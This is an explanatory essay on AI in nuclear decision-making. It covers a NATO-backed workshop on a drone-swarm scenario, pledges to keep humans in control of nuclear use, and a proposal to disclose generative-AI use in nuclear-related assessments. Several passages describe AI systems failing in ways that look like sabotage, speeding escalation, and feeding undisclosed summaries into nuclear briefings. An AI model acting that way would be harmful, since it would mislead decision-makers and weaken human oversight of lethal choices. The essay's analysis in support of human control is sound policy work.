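The Atlantic Council's study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist looked at how people might react to military AI. At a workshop in Washington, participants considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a large swarm of AI-enabled drones. They preferred to respond with diplomacy or electronic warfare and thought a nuclear explosion intended to disable electronics would be politically unacceptable. The study concludes that the likelihood of nuclear use depends on the target, the damage and the number of dead, and that using AI does not by itself change it.

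The study does find that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for error and miscalculation. A complicated system can fail in ways that look like sabotage, so a government whose warning software broke down in a crisis might think an attack had begun. These conclusions rest on interviews, scenarios and the views of workshop participants, who were not under the pressure of a real crisis. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overload decision-makers with information. Groen, by contrast, hoped that AI would spare commanders from that overload.

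The stated U.S. position is that people will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must control that decision, though Shanahan points out that the agreement is not binding. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, said his headquarters would never have a machine like the one that controls the missiles in the film *WarGames*. He told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

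Cotton wants AI to help him give the president options in minutes instead of hours. This could allow a more careful decision. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so if software cut the preparation of options from 15 minutes to 3, the president would have 12 more minutes to think. But the speed could lead everyone to expect a faster answer. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs also quotes, expects planners with very little time to have stronger reasons to rely on AI.

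A rule that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not cover everything that influences the decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. Their statement is broader than the agreement between Biden and Xi, but Shanahan notes that it does not mention AI. He found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considers indirect use all but certain. For example, a language model might summarise intelligence for a conventional operation, and the summary might end up in a briefing on the enemy's nuclear intentions.

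The leaders who receive that briefing may not know that AI helped write it. Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm in 1983 partly because he knew the warning system was new, and an officer who doesn't know that software was involved lacks that kind of reason for doubt. Shanahan therefore wants staffs to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The rule would be easy to adopt but hard to follow completely, because an analyst may not know that another agency's report began as an AI-generated summary.
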